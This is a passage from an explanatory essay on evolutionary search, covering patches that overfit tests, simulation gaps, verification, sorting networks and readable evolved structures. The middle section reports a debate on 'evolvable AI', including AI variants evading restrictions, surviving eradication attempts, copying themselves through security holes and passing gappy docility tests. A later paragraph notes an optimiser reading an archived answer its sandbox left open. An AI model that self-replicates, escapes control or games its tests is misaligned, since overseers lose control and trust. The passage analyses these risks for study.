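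Test scores may also have given selection very little guidance, because for most of the defects the original program failed only one test, so a candidate either fixed that test or gained nothing. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. The figures are therefore strong evidence that passing tests is a poor substitute for correctness, but weaker evidence about what happens when evolution runs for a long time on a flawed score.

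Qi and colleagues weren't neutral, since two of them, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, worked on competing repair systems. However, for each incorrect patch they supplied a test case that exposed the fault, so readers can check the verdicts themselves. By their count, 36 of the 105 "defects" in the benchmark were deliberate changes to what the software did, which no repair system could be expected to guess.

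Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Claire Le Goues and Yuriy Brun studied the same problem in 2015 with small programs written by students. They had GenProg and a similar tool repair the programs using one set of tests, then graded the patches with a separate set. The patches often overfitted, meaning they suited the tests used during repair but not the wider task. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was about as likely to break something as to fix it.

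Le Goues had helped create GenProg, so the study was partly the repair community's own response to the problem. Novice programmers in the study overfitted too, and their patches were no better than GenProg's by this measure, which is a modest defence of GenProg. The anecdote collection, whose authors include other GenProg researchers, is more optimistic. It reports that in every case it describes, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs. That may be true of those cases, but fixing the tests wasn't enough in Qi and colleagues' reruns.

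### From simulation to a real robot

In program repair, a patch runs on the same kind of computer during the search and afterwards, but robot controllers often have to move from a simulation to the physical world. Researchers evolve them in simulation because it can run much faster than real time. However, no simulator matches the world exactly, and a controller that depends on one of the differences will do worse on the real robot. Roboticists call this loss of performance the reality gap. Even an error much smaller than the bug Sims found may cause it, such as assuming slightly less wheel slip than the real robot has.

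Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, proposed that a simulation should model only the few features of the world that the behaviour needs. The programmer varies these features slightly from trial to trial, so controllers have to tolerate inaccuracy. Everything else changes at random between trials, by so much that a controller relying on it can't score consistently.

Suppose a robot has to drive down a corridor and turn left at the end, and the simulated corridor always takes 40 steps. A controller that counts to 40 and turns gets a perfect score without using its sensors. On a real floor the wheels slip, and the robot turns into the wall. If the simulated corridor takes anywhere from 30 to 50 steps, with each length equally likely, counting to 40 works in only one trial in 21. A controller that turns when its front sensor detects the end wall works every time, so selection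 now favours it.

Thompson's plan to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures followed the same reasoning, as did randomising the order of food and poison. But it is hard to know what to randomise. If Cheney's simulator had picked its time step at random, regardless of body size, small bodies would have lost their special advantage, but nobody would have thought to do that without first suspecting that the time step mattered. Even when Ofria randomised the right thing, his organisms evolved a way to pass the test by chance.

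Another approach is to use the simulation only to suggest solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large, varied collection of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. When the real robot was damaged, it tried promising gaits from the collection and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. An error in the simulator could waste some trials, but a gait had to work on the real robot before anyone relied on it.

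### Selection that nobody sets

In all these cases, a person chose what to reward or remove. Nobody chose a score in Tierra, and parasites appeared because programs that copied themselves with a neighbour's code happened to reproduce more successfully. In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about whether something similar could happen with AI. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution.

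The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In an ecosystem, variants spread because they persist, obtain resources or evade restrictions, whether or not people want them to. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the authors consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe. They also accept that people still maintain today's AI systems, and that experiments in open-ended self-improvement mostly stay in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

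The researchers don't regard breeding as safe, though. A figure from their paper, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts AI with farm animals. Farmers have selected for traits that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode their control over how those systems reproduce.

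The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how close we are to an ecosystem scenario. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones, though both agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that a market with many different users and developers still isn't blind selection. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs and produced many kinds of dog rather than one selfish kind. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

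Boudry does agree with one of the paper's main warnings, that any attempt to eradicate self-replicating AI that isn't fully effective would favour the variants best at escaping it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The same thing happened on a small scale in Ofria's test environment, which removed most of the fast mutants but left survivors whose descendants it couldn't detect.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. They also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting security holes. They say such copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though it isn't itself a result of evolution.

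In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging systems only from the outside is "not without risk", but replies that dog breeders did the same for millennia. He also thinks that AI systems that appear deceptive have no stake in the outcome, because their future copies don't depend on whether the deception works.

Boudry is probably right that people still do most of the selecting. But GenProg's developers fully controlled which patches survived, and most of the plausible patches were still wrong. Breeders get whatever raises their score, so those who want docile systems will select for systems that pass their tests of docility, and those tests may have gaps. The program repair results are not evidence that such gaps lead to selfish or aggressive systems. That claim would need a further argument.

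The debate is hard to settle partly because neither side says exactly when breeding turns into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in its successors, how those changes arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach outside itself. They would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, model versions and other parts that one system can pass to another. These records would at least show which variants had spread, although, as with EQU, explaining why they spread might take further experiments. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of the limits they propose are flat rules, such as a ban on systems deploying themselves without supervision.

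## What can tests and proofs establish?

Gaps in a set of tests are less worrying if the tests are a random sample of the inputs that a program will meet, because we can then calculate how much they are likely to have missed. Suppose the program is wrong on a fraction p of those inputs. Its chance of passing n independent random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if a program passes all n tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. In other words, a program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one of the tests at least 95 per cent of the time.

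Some of the search programs that Wolfson and colleagues evolved failed on a single key. In a list of 2,500 numbers, that is a failure rate of 0.04 per cent. Such a program passes 100 random tests about 96 per cent of the time, and we would need about 7,500 tests for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the failure.

The calculation assumes that people will use the program on the same mix of inputs as in the tests. If the program fails only on the last key in the list, and one search in ten is for that key, it will be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

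The tests that an evolutionary algorithm uses for selection can't support the 3/n bound, because the algorithm picked the program for passing them. Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs, each wrong on its own random 5 per cent of inputs, and scores them all on the same 100 tests. Each program has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing every test, so about 59 will. The bound would put their failure rates below 3 per cent, although the true rate is 5 per cent. Evolution can make this worse, because programs that pass most of the tests leave offspring, which can adapt to the remaining tests one at a time.

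The solution is to choose one program first and then test it on new random inputs. If it fails and we try another, the new tests become part of the selection too, but a few retries weaken the guarantee only slightly. Even if we tried all 59 programs, raising the bound from 3/n to about 7/n would account for this.

### Programming exercises with unseen cases

Researchers in genetic programming use a similar procedure. In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a suite of 29 beginners' programming problems, such as finding the smallest of four numbers. Each has training cases for the search and unseen cases for a final test. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) found 54 papers that used the suite. By May 2021, researchers had reported at least one success on 26 of the 29 problems. Results tended to be worse on problems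 that had several subproblems or needed loops or recursion.

A method that succeeds once may still be unreliable. According to *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019), genetic programming solved some of these problems in over 75 runs out of 100, and others in only about 25. These runs used lexicase selection, which puts the training cases in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, then the second, and so on until one remains. A program that handles an unusual case well can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor.

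In these figures, a run counts as a success only if its program also passes the unseen cases. Other papers use different terms. In *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023), a "solution" is a program that passes the training cases, and it "generalizes" if it passes the unseen ones too.

The 2019 experiments also shortened each successful program automatically before the final test, because earlier work had found that this improved results on unseen cases. The simplifier may remove anything that doesn't change the program's behaviour on the training cases. This is a weaker requirement than for the sound simplification rules described earlier, which preserve behaviour on every input. Suppose the correct program is x + 3, and evolution produces this:

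if x > 1000 then 0, else x + 3

If no training case is above 1,000, the simplifier can delete the test and the first branch, which makes the program correct everywhere. But it can also delete a correct rule, such as the rule for century years in a leap-year program, if the training cases include no such years.

*Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023) describes PSB2, a later and more difficult suite of 25 problems, each with a million training cases and a million test cases. A program that passed a million independent random tests would probably have a failure rate below three in a million, but another million runs might still produce a few errors.

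### An antenna for a spacecraft

A physical design also has to work outside the simulator. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues at NASA used two evolutionary algorithms, with different encodings and fitness functions, to design an antenna for its Space Technology 5 mission. They built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm and compared them with a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral) that the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

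The mission's requirements changed while the evolved antennas were going through flight qualification. The first antennas worked as well as before, but they had evolved to meet the old requirements. The researchers made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, and within a month they had evolved, built and tested two new antennas. NASA approved one of them and installed it on the spacecraft. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) report that the laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulations.

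NASA approved the antenna without needing to know why its shape worked. Measurements a few degrees apart are also informative about the directions in between, because an antenna's signal strength usually changes gradually with direction. A program can be right for every key except one, so tests of neighbouring inputs are much less informative.

### Sorting zeros and ones

For some structures, a complete check takes relatively few tests. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The zero-one principle, which Hillis relied on in 1990, is that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, compared with about 21 trillion orders of 16 different numbers.

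To see why the principle holds, suppose a network leaves a 7 ahead of a 5. We can replace every number in the input below 7 with 0 and all the others with 1. The comparators move these zeros and ones just as they moved the original numbers, except that they might leave two equal digits unswapped, which doesn't change the result. The network therefore leaves a 1 ahead of a 0, so any network that fails on ordinary numbers also fails on some list of zeros and ones.

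Here is what a network of five comparators for four numbers does to 1010:

| Comparator (positions) | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0110 |
| 3 and 4 | 0101 |
| 1 and 3 | 0101 |
| 2 and 4 | 0101 |
| 2 and 3 | 0011 |

Running the network on the other 15 binary lists shows that it sorts those too. If we remove the last comparator, it still sorts 12 of the 16 lists, but fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010.

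This network is also easy to explain. The first two comparators put each pair in order, the third brings the smallest number to the front, and the fourth sends the largest to the end. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and the last comparator sorts them.

The zero-one principle applies only to networks that sort every binary list. The four-comparator version sorts three-quarters of the binary lists, but only eight of the 24 orders of four different numbers. The principle also doesn't apply to sorting programs in general. A program that counts the zeros in its input, writes that many zeros and fills the rest with ones would sort every binary list but give the wrong output for any other list.

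### Tests that evolve

Hillis wanted to sort 16 numbers with as few comparators as possible. In 1962, Bose and Nelson had published a general method that needed 65, which they conjectured was the minimum. Others got this down to 63 in 1964, and to 62 and then 60 in 1969.

Each network in Hillis's population had between 60 and 120 comparators. He started them all with the same 32, because most of the smallest known networks began that way. He scored each network by the share of lists it sorted in a random sample. He ran a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the best network had 65 comparators. After the first few generations, nearly all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish between them.

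He then let the tests evolve as well, in a second population he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for each list that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. When a flaw became common among the networks, tests that exposed it spread, which gave an advantage to networks without it. The best network now had 61 comparators, one more than the record.

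Hillis says that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he doesn't say how many he made. Co-evolution can also stall. If every parasite defeats every network, for example, all the networks get the same score and selection can't favor any of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this kind of problem disengagement and reports signs that reducing the parasites' virulence helps when evolving sorting networks.

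Checking the 61-comparator network completely takes about 4 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. But the check doesn't give us an explanation like the one for the five-comparator network, or help us sort 17 numbers. Bose and Nelson's network was longer, but it came with a method for building others.

Researchers can also use formal analysis to measure how inaccurate a comparator network is. *AxMED* (2025) starts with networks that find the median of several numbers, and evolves smaller ones that only approximate it. It uses formal analysis to calculate the distribution of each network's errors, and evaluates the network by that distribution.

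### Collecting counterexamples

There is no zero-one principle for programs in general, but a solver can sometimes reason about all inputs at once by turning the question into logic. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a common way of using one:

1. A synthesiser proposes a program that meets the specification on a small set of inputs.
2. A verifier looks for any permitted input on which the program violates the specification.
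3. If it finds one, it adds this counterexample to the set, and the synthesiser tries again. If it proves that there are none, the program is correct.

The synthesiser can be an evolutionary algorithm. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) ran genetic programming alongside several other ways of proposing programs. Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan later developed counterexample-driven genetic programming, in which the counterexamples become the tests that determine fitness. The tests come from failures, as in Hillis's experiment, but here the solver may also be able to prove that no failures remain.

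In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, Katz and Peled (2014) used this approach to evolve a program that averages two whole numbers and rounds down. This is difficult because computers usually store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, so the sum of the two may be too large to store. The table shows three of the evolved programs, with our own examples in four-digit binary, where the largest number is 15.

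| Program | Average of 12 and 10 | Average of 3 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the numbers, then halve the sum | 3 (wrong) | 4 |
| Halve each number, rounding down, then add | 11 | 3 (wrong) |
| (X and Y) + half of (X xor Y) | 11 | 4 |

The solver found two large numbers on which the first program fails and two odd numbers on which the second fails. It proved the third correct for every pair.

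The third program looks obscure, but it has a short explanation. "X and Y" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "X xor Y" keeps those that are 1 in only one of them. The shared digits count twice in the sum and the others once, so

X + Y = 2 × (X and Y) + (X xor Y)

Halving both sides gives the program. The solver proved the program correct without producing this explanation.

### Partial credit from a model checker

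A verifier that answers only yes or no gives evolution very little guidance, as with GenProg when only one test was failing. Katz and Peled therefore modified a model checker, a tool that explores every state a system can reach. For each requirement, it distinguished between programs that met it in none, some or all of their possible runs. It also had an intermediate level for programs that failed only if they endlessly made choices that avoided a route to success.

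They applied it to the mutual exclusion problem, in which two processes share a resource, such as a printer, and must never use it at the same time. The task was to evolve the code that each process runs before and after using the resource. Among other requirements, a process had to get access if the other wasn't trying to use the resource, and neither could wait forever. The ban on simultaneous use took priority, since otherwise a program that let both processes in immediately would get credit for never making them wait.

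Each run began with 150 programs and continued for up to 2,000 rounds. Many runs first settled on programs that used two shared bits and couldn't get completely stuck, but could keep one process waiting forever. In one case, a mutation then added a line that made a process use a third bit to record that it had just had its turn. This slightly lowered the program's score because the fitness function penalised length. A second mutation made the waiting process check that bit, which produced a correct solution similar to a famous one by Dekker. As with EQU in Avida, a slightly harmful change made a later useful one possible.

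Katz and Peled's results cover two processes. No general method can decide whether a program of this kind works for every number of processes, even for a single fixed requirement. For such problems, Katz and Peled save the sizes and arrangements on which earlier candidates failed, and check new candidates exhaustively on those. Passing these checks is strong evidence that a program is correct, but it doesn't prove that the program works for other sizes or arrangements.

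They applied the same idea to α-core, an existing protocol for coordinating several processes. They first evolved an arrangement of processes in which the protocol failed, then evolved a correction that changed a single line.

### Shrinking circuits without changing what they do

A digital circuit without feedback has a finite number of input combinations, so in principle they can all be tested, but each additional input doubles the work. *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware* (Vasicek and Sekanina, 2011) avoids this by starting with a working circuit from a conventional design tool and evolving smaller versions of it.

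Each mutated circuit was joined to the original so that both received the same inputs. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searched for an input on which the two circuits' outputs differed. If it found one, the mutant got the worst possible score. If it proved that none existed, the score depended on how few gates the mutant used.

| Inputs | Time to try every input | Time with the SAT solver |
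| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 16 | 0.27 ms | 0.53 ms |
| 20 | 5.2 ms | 0.78 ms |
| 24 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | 57 seconds (estimated) | 1.35 ms |

These times are for circuits that determine whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. Trying every combination of input values was faster for circuits with up to 16 inputs, but the solver was about 150 times as fast for circuits with 24.

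Vasicek and Sekanina report that evolution produced circuits with 37.8 per cent fewer gates on average than the conventional tool did on a set of standard benchmarks. By our calculation, the best results they list for 11 circuits come to a reduction of about 33 per cent. The circuits had up to 128 inputs, far too many to test every combination. However, evolution took hours and used much more computing time than the conventional tool, and they warned that the solver could perform badly on multipliers.

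*Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs* (Vasicek, 2015) first ran a quick simulation of each mutant on random inputs and sent only those that passed to the solver. Rejecting bad mutants quickly was useful because only about 0.5 per cent were equivalent to their parents. The method reduced the number of gates by 34 per cent on average across 100 circuits, in runs of 15 minutes.

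For most of the circuits, 64 random inputs eliminated over 90 per cent of the faulty mutants. But for five circuits, more than half of the faulty mutants passed 2,048 random inputs. By the 3/n bound, a mutant that passes that many tests probably fails on less than about 0.15 per cent of inputs. This result is consistent with the bound, because a circuit that fails that rarely is still faulty. Vasicek suspects that later gates masked many of the errors, much as changes deep inside large evolved programs often have no effect on the output.

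### When proofs take too long

Approximate circuits save area and power by allowing small errors, which many neural networks can tolerate. *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) notes that researchers who evolve these circuits usually check small ones on every input, and use formal methods or estimate the error for larger ones.

In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolved multipliers that can switch between four levels of accuracy, each with a limit on the worst error. A SAT solver checks all four limits at once. Finding an input that breaks a limit is often quick, but proving that no such input exists can take much longer. A time limit keeps one difficult proof from holding up the whole search, but it may also cause the search to discard multipliers that meet all four error limits.

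The researchers therefore sent candidates on which the solver ran out of time to other processors, which tried every input while the search continued. With 8-bit multipliers and limits between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, fewer than 1 per cent of the solver's calls timed out, but these supplied 81 to 87 per cent of the circuits that passed. With 16-bit multipliers and a limit of half a second, the solver approved no circuits on its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the combined method used twice as many worker processes, but the results are good evidence that a circuit is more likely to be correct if the solver runs out of time on it.

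### Checking each answer

Another option is to leave the program unverified and check every answer it gives. This works when answers are easier to check than to find. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) evolves the code of SAT solvers. If a solver reports that a formula can be true, the system checks the solver's proposed values by putting them into the formula. If the solver reports that the formula can't be true, it must also supply a proof, which a separate program checks. A solver gets credit for speed only if all its answers pass.

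These checks don't show that the evolved solver will be right on new formulas. But users who keep the checker running can reject any wrong answer, so a faulty solver can at worst fail to give an acceptable one. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for other problems and reports back which part of the specification a wrong answer violated. In AlphaEvolve, language models write the variants, and mathematicians can likewise check the constructions it finds without trusting the program that produced them.

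Spacecraft controllers need guarantees before anyone uses them. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) therefore evolved each controller together with a certificate, usually a Lyapunov function that has to decrease as the spacecraft moves. For example, if a controller halves the distance x to the target at every step, x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the spacecraft approaches the target from any starting distance. The real certificates involve several variables, but a computer can still check the simpler ones exactly in milliseconds.

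In a docking experiment, researchers reserved half the survivor places for candidates with valid certificates, and every run produced new certified designs. Without this rule, no run did, and a later attempt to certify the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search succeeded for only two. So it may not be enough to evolve a good controller first and look for a proof afterwards.

A certificate is valid however the design was found. In separate tests, Jain and colleagues let several optimisers run the search, and one of them read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible. That is a problem for comparing optimisers, but a certified controller still has the property that its certificate proves.

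### What Rice's theorem rules out

In the 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking programs. His theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program always returns its input plus one. Given any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then returns its own input plus one. The new program has this property if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

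The theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to verify, and a checker can still avoid ever being wrong if it sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted kinds of program that always finish on a finite set of inputs. Katz and Peled's program for averages, for example, had no loops. An evolutionary system can also discard the candidates that a checker can't decide, though this loses some correct ones.

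The obstacle to verifying finite structures is the amount of computation required. Testing every combination of inputs to a circuit with 64 binary inputs would take about 585 years at a billion combinations per second. SAT solvers can verify many circuits without testing every combination, but no known method is fast for all circuits.

### The specification and the model

A proof is also only as useful as its specification. A program that never lets either process use the printer satisfies the ban on simultaneous use, so Katz and Peled needed the other requirements.

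In other cases the specification is clear, but meeting it doesn't show that the result is useful. The proofs for the evolved multipliers guarantee a maximum error for a single multiplication, but users care about the accuracy of the whole neural network. With a maximum error of 2.5 per cent and a little extra training, a network for recognising handwritten digits kept its accuracy of 99.2 per cent, while a network for a harder image task dropped from 78.3 to 74.5 per cent. The researchers had to test the networks to find this out.

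For physical systems, a proof also depends on a model of the world. Jain and colleagues verified their pursuit controllers in a model that uses Euler's method, the same method that Sims's swimmers exploited. When they calculated the motion between control updates in a different way, the ranking of the best designs changed. Lean, the proof checker they used, can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check that the theorem is the one the engineers needed.

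Thompson's tone discriminator is an extreme example of what a model can leave out. Its first ancestor to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as a circuit that didn't respond, so a proof based only on that diagram would have to be wrong about one of them.

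## Can evolution be made to produce readable structures?

Proving that an evolved multiplier stays within its error limit doesn't make its wiring easier to follow. To get a readable structure, researchers have to change the search. Readability is hard to put into a fitness function because it depends on the reader, so they usually reward or require something easier to measure, such as few connections or short code, and hope the result is readable.

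### Goals that share parts

Kashtan and Alon changed the goal during the run. One of their tasks used an artificial retina of eight pixels, and each half of the retina has certain patterns that count as objects. A network might first have to report whether both sides contain an object. Later the goal changes to whether either side does, and then it changes back.

This favours separate parts because they can make it easier to adapt to a new goal. For example, a network might have one part that outputs 1 for an object on the left, another that outputs 1 for an object on the right, and a final unit that adds the two. The network answers the "both" question if the final unit switches on at a total of 2 and the "either" question if it switches on at 1, so one mutation is enough to follow a change of goal. A network that mixes left and right pixels from the first layer may need many mutations,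 so its descendants fall behind after every change.

According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular and adapted quickly under changing goals, but did neither under a fixed goal. Kashtan, Noor and Alon reported in 2007 that changing the goal can also speed up evolution.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply goals that share subproblems. A person who already knows that the task splits into a left half and a right half has done part of the interpretation in advance. The goals also have to change often enough, since the effect is weaker when changes are rare.

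### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and added a cost for connections, equal to the sum of their squared lengths. In each run, they evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the "both" question. They selected for performance alone in 50 runs, and for both performance and low cost in another 50. Cost was the less important objective and affected selection only 25 per cent of the time.

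They measured modularity with a quantity called Q. A program divides the network into modules in the way that makes Q as large as possible. In its simplest form,

Q = sum over modules of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

where L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the number of connection ends at the module's nodes. The second term is the share of connections we would expect inside the module if the network were wired at random. Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one module would give a Q of 0.

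| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the 256 patterns classified correctly (median) | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs whose best two-way split puts left and right pixels in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs needed to collect 50 perfect networks | 320 | 110 |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" (median) | 65 | 3 |

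So in this experiment, penalizing connections improved performance. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer values to get right. They also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect networks that were tangled with high connection costs as well as ones that were modular with low connection costs. Selection for performance alone therefore doesn't push a perfect but tangled network to become modular. Selection also has to favor having fewer connections. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but selection didn't penalize connections, the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

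We shouldn't expect an improvement everywhere. Clune and colleagues accept the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually beats the best possible modular one, but they argue that evolution may never find that non-modular design. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, report that connection costs also produce hierarchy, meaning modules built of smaller modules, again with better performance and faster adaptation. Without the cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

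### Does the wiring show what the parts do?

Q depends only on the wiring, so two networks with the same connections but different weights have the same Q, even if only one computes something useful. A high Q therefore shows that a network has clusters, but not that each cluster has its own function.

Clune and colleagues' own results give good reason for caution. They also tested a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Penalizing connections raised Q on this task too, though less than on the separable one. In randomly generated networks, those with less wiring also tended to be more modular, regardless of performance. Some of the rise in Q must therefore come from sparse wiring itself.

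They looked separately for modularity of function. In 39 per cent of the runs with connection costs, the network had one unit whose output was always correct for the left half and another whose output was always correct for the right. No run without costs had such a pair. A pair like this is much better evidence than Q, because someone who knows about the two units can predict what disabling either one will do. But most of the networks with connection costs had no such pair, so a reader who assumed that every cluster was a working part would often be wrong.

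Clune and colleagues say that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's argument makes this plausible, but Clune and colleagues didn't test it by asking people to predict what the networks would do.

### Pictures bred without a target

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variants. Anyone could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a goal for the site as a whole, and visitors often changed their minds about what to breed when a picture began to look like something else, such as an egg that began to look like a teapot.

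Each picture came from a small neural network. The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. We can also draw the output of any internal unit the same way, so a reader can see what each unit contributes. The networks started small, and an algorithm called NEAT occasionally added units and connections.

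In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with networks trained to draw the same pictures. They first rewrote each Picbreeder network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then gave a copy of each layered network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The trained networks drew pictures practically identical to the originals.

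The two networks look quite different inside. In the Picbreeder skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the final output.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation. Here are two formulas for a pair of eyes, where x is the horizontal position and bump(z) is 1 when z is 0 and falls to 0 by the time z is 0.2 away:

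bump(|x| − 0.5)

bump(x − 0.5) + bump(x + 0.5)

Both formulas draw the same eyes. If we change 0.5 to 0.6 in the first, both eyes move outwards. The second is fractured, because we have to find and change two numbers to move both eyes, and changing only one makes the face lopsided. It would also be entangled if one of those numbers set the width of the mouth too.

The researchers tested their networks in much the same way, varying one weight at a time through a range of values and drawing the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture and breaks its symmetry. The Picbreeder networks therefore come closer to supporting an interpretation in the sense used here.

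### Why three pictures can't settle it

Three pictures are a small sample, and the researchers chose which weight sweeps to print. They say they tried to show both methods at their best while staying representative, and they published all the sweeps, so readers can check. They also cite an earlier study led by Joost Huizinga, which found that such organisation was common in Picbreeder networks.

A harder problem is that the two kinds of network differ in several ways at once. The Picbreeder networks had no target, started small, and depended on the taste of people, who tend to like symmetry. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before any of them resembled a skull, so later features could build on it. The target pictures also came from Picbreeder, so a compact, symmetrical network was certain to exist for each of them, whereas one might not exist for a photograph.

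Some evidence suggests that the absence of a fixed target matters more than the algorithm. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and got networks with many more units and connections than the originals. But a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one, and Kumar and colleagues treat this result only as a hint.

One objection is that the trained networks might be well organised in a way that single units and weights don't reveal, with meaningful directions of change running across many units at once. Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of units that captured most of the variation, and moved the weights in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one still didn't. These results make such hidden organisation less likely but don't rule out every possible rearrangement.

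They also suspect that large language models are fractured. One of their examples is GPT-3, a 2020 model that could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. But we can't infer much about either model's internals from these results, because the researchers' own skull example shows that identical outputs can come from very different internals.

Picbreeder's method is severely limited because it can't produce a skull on request, let alone a circuit that meets a specification. Most of the pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them, and a visitor who insisted on a particular picture would have turned the process back into a search for a fixed target.

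### Getting there by training

Several follow-ups try to get the same kind of organisation from gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and trained it. With suitable settings, some internal units became symmetrical. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns more regular. Pruning to the same size with three standard methods didn't have this effect.

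To compare networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images, whether the picture still showed the same object. A network's score is the share of its weights that could be changed this way without losing the object. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped quickly with more or fewer. Changing a weight that does nothing also keeps the object, so the score measures robustness at least as much as readable organisation.

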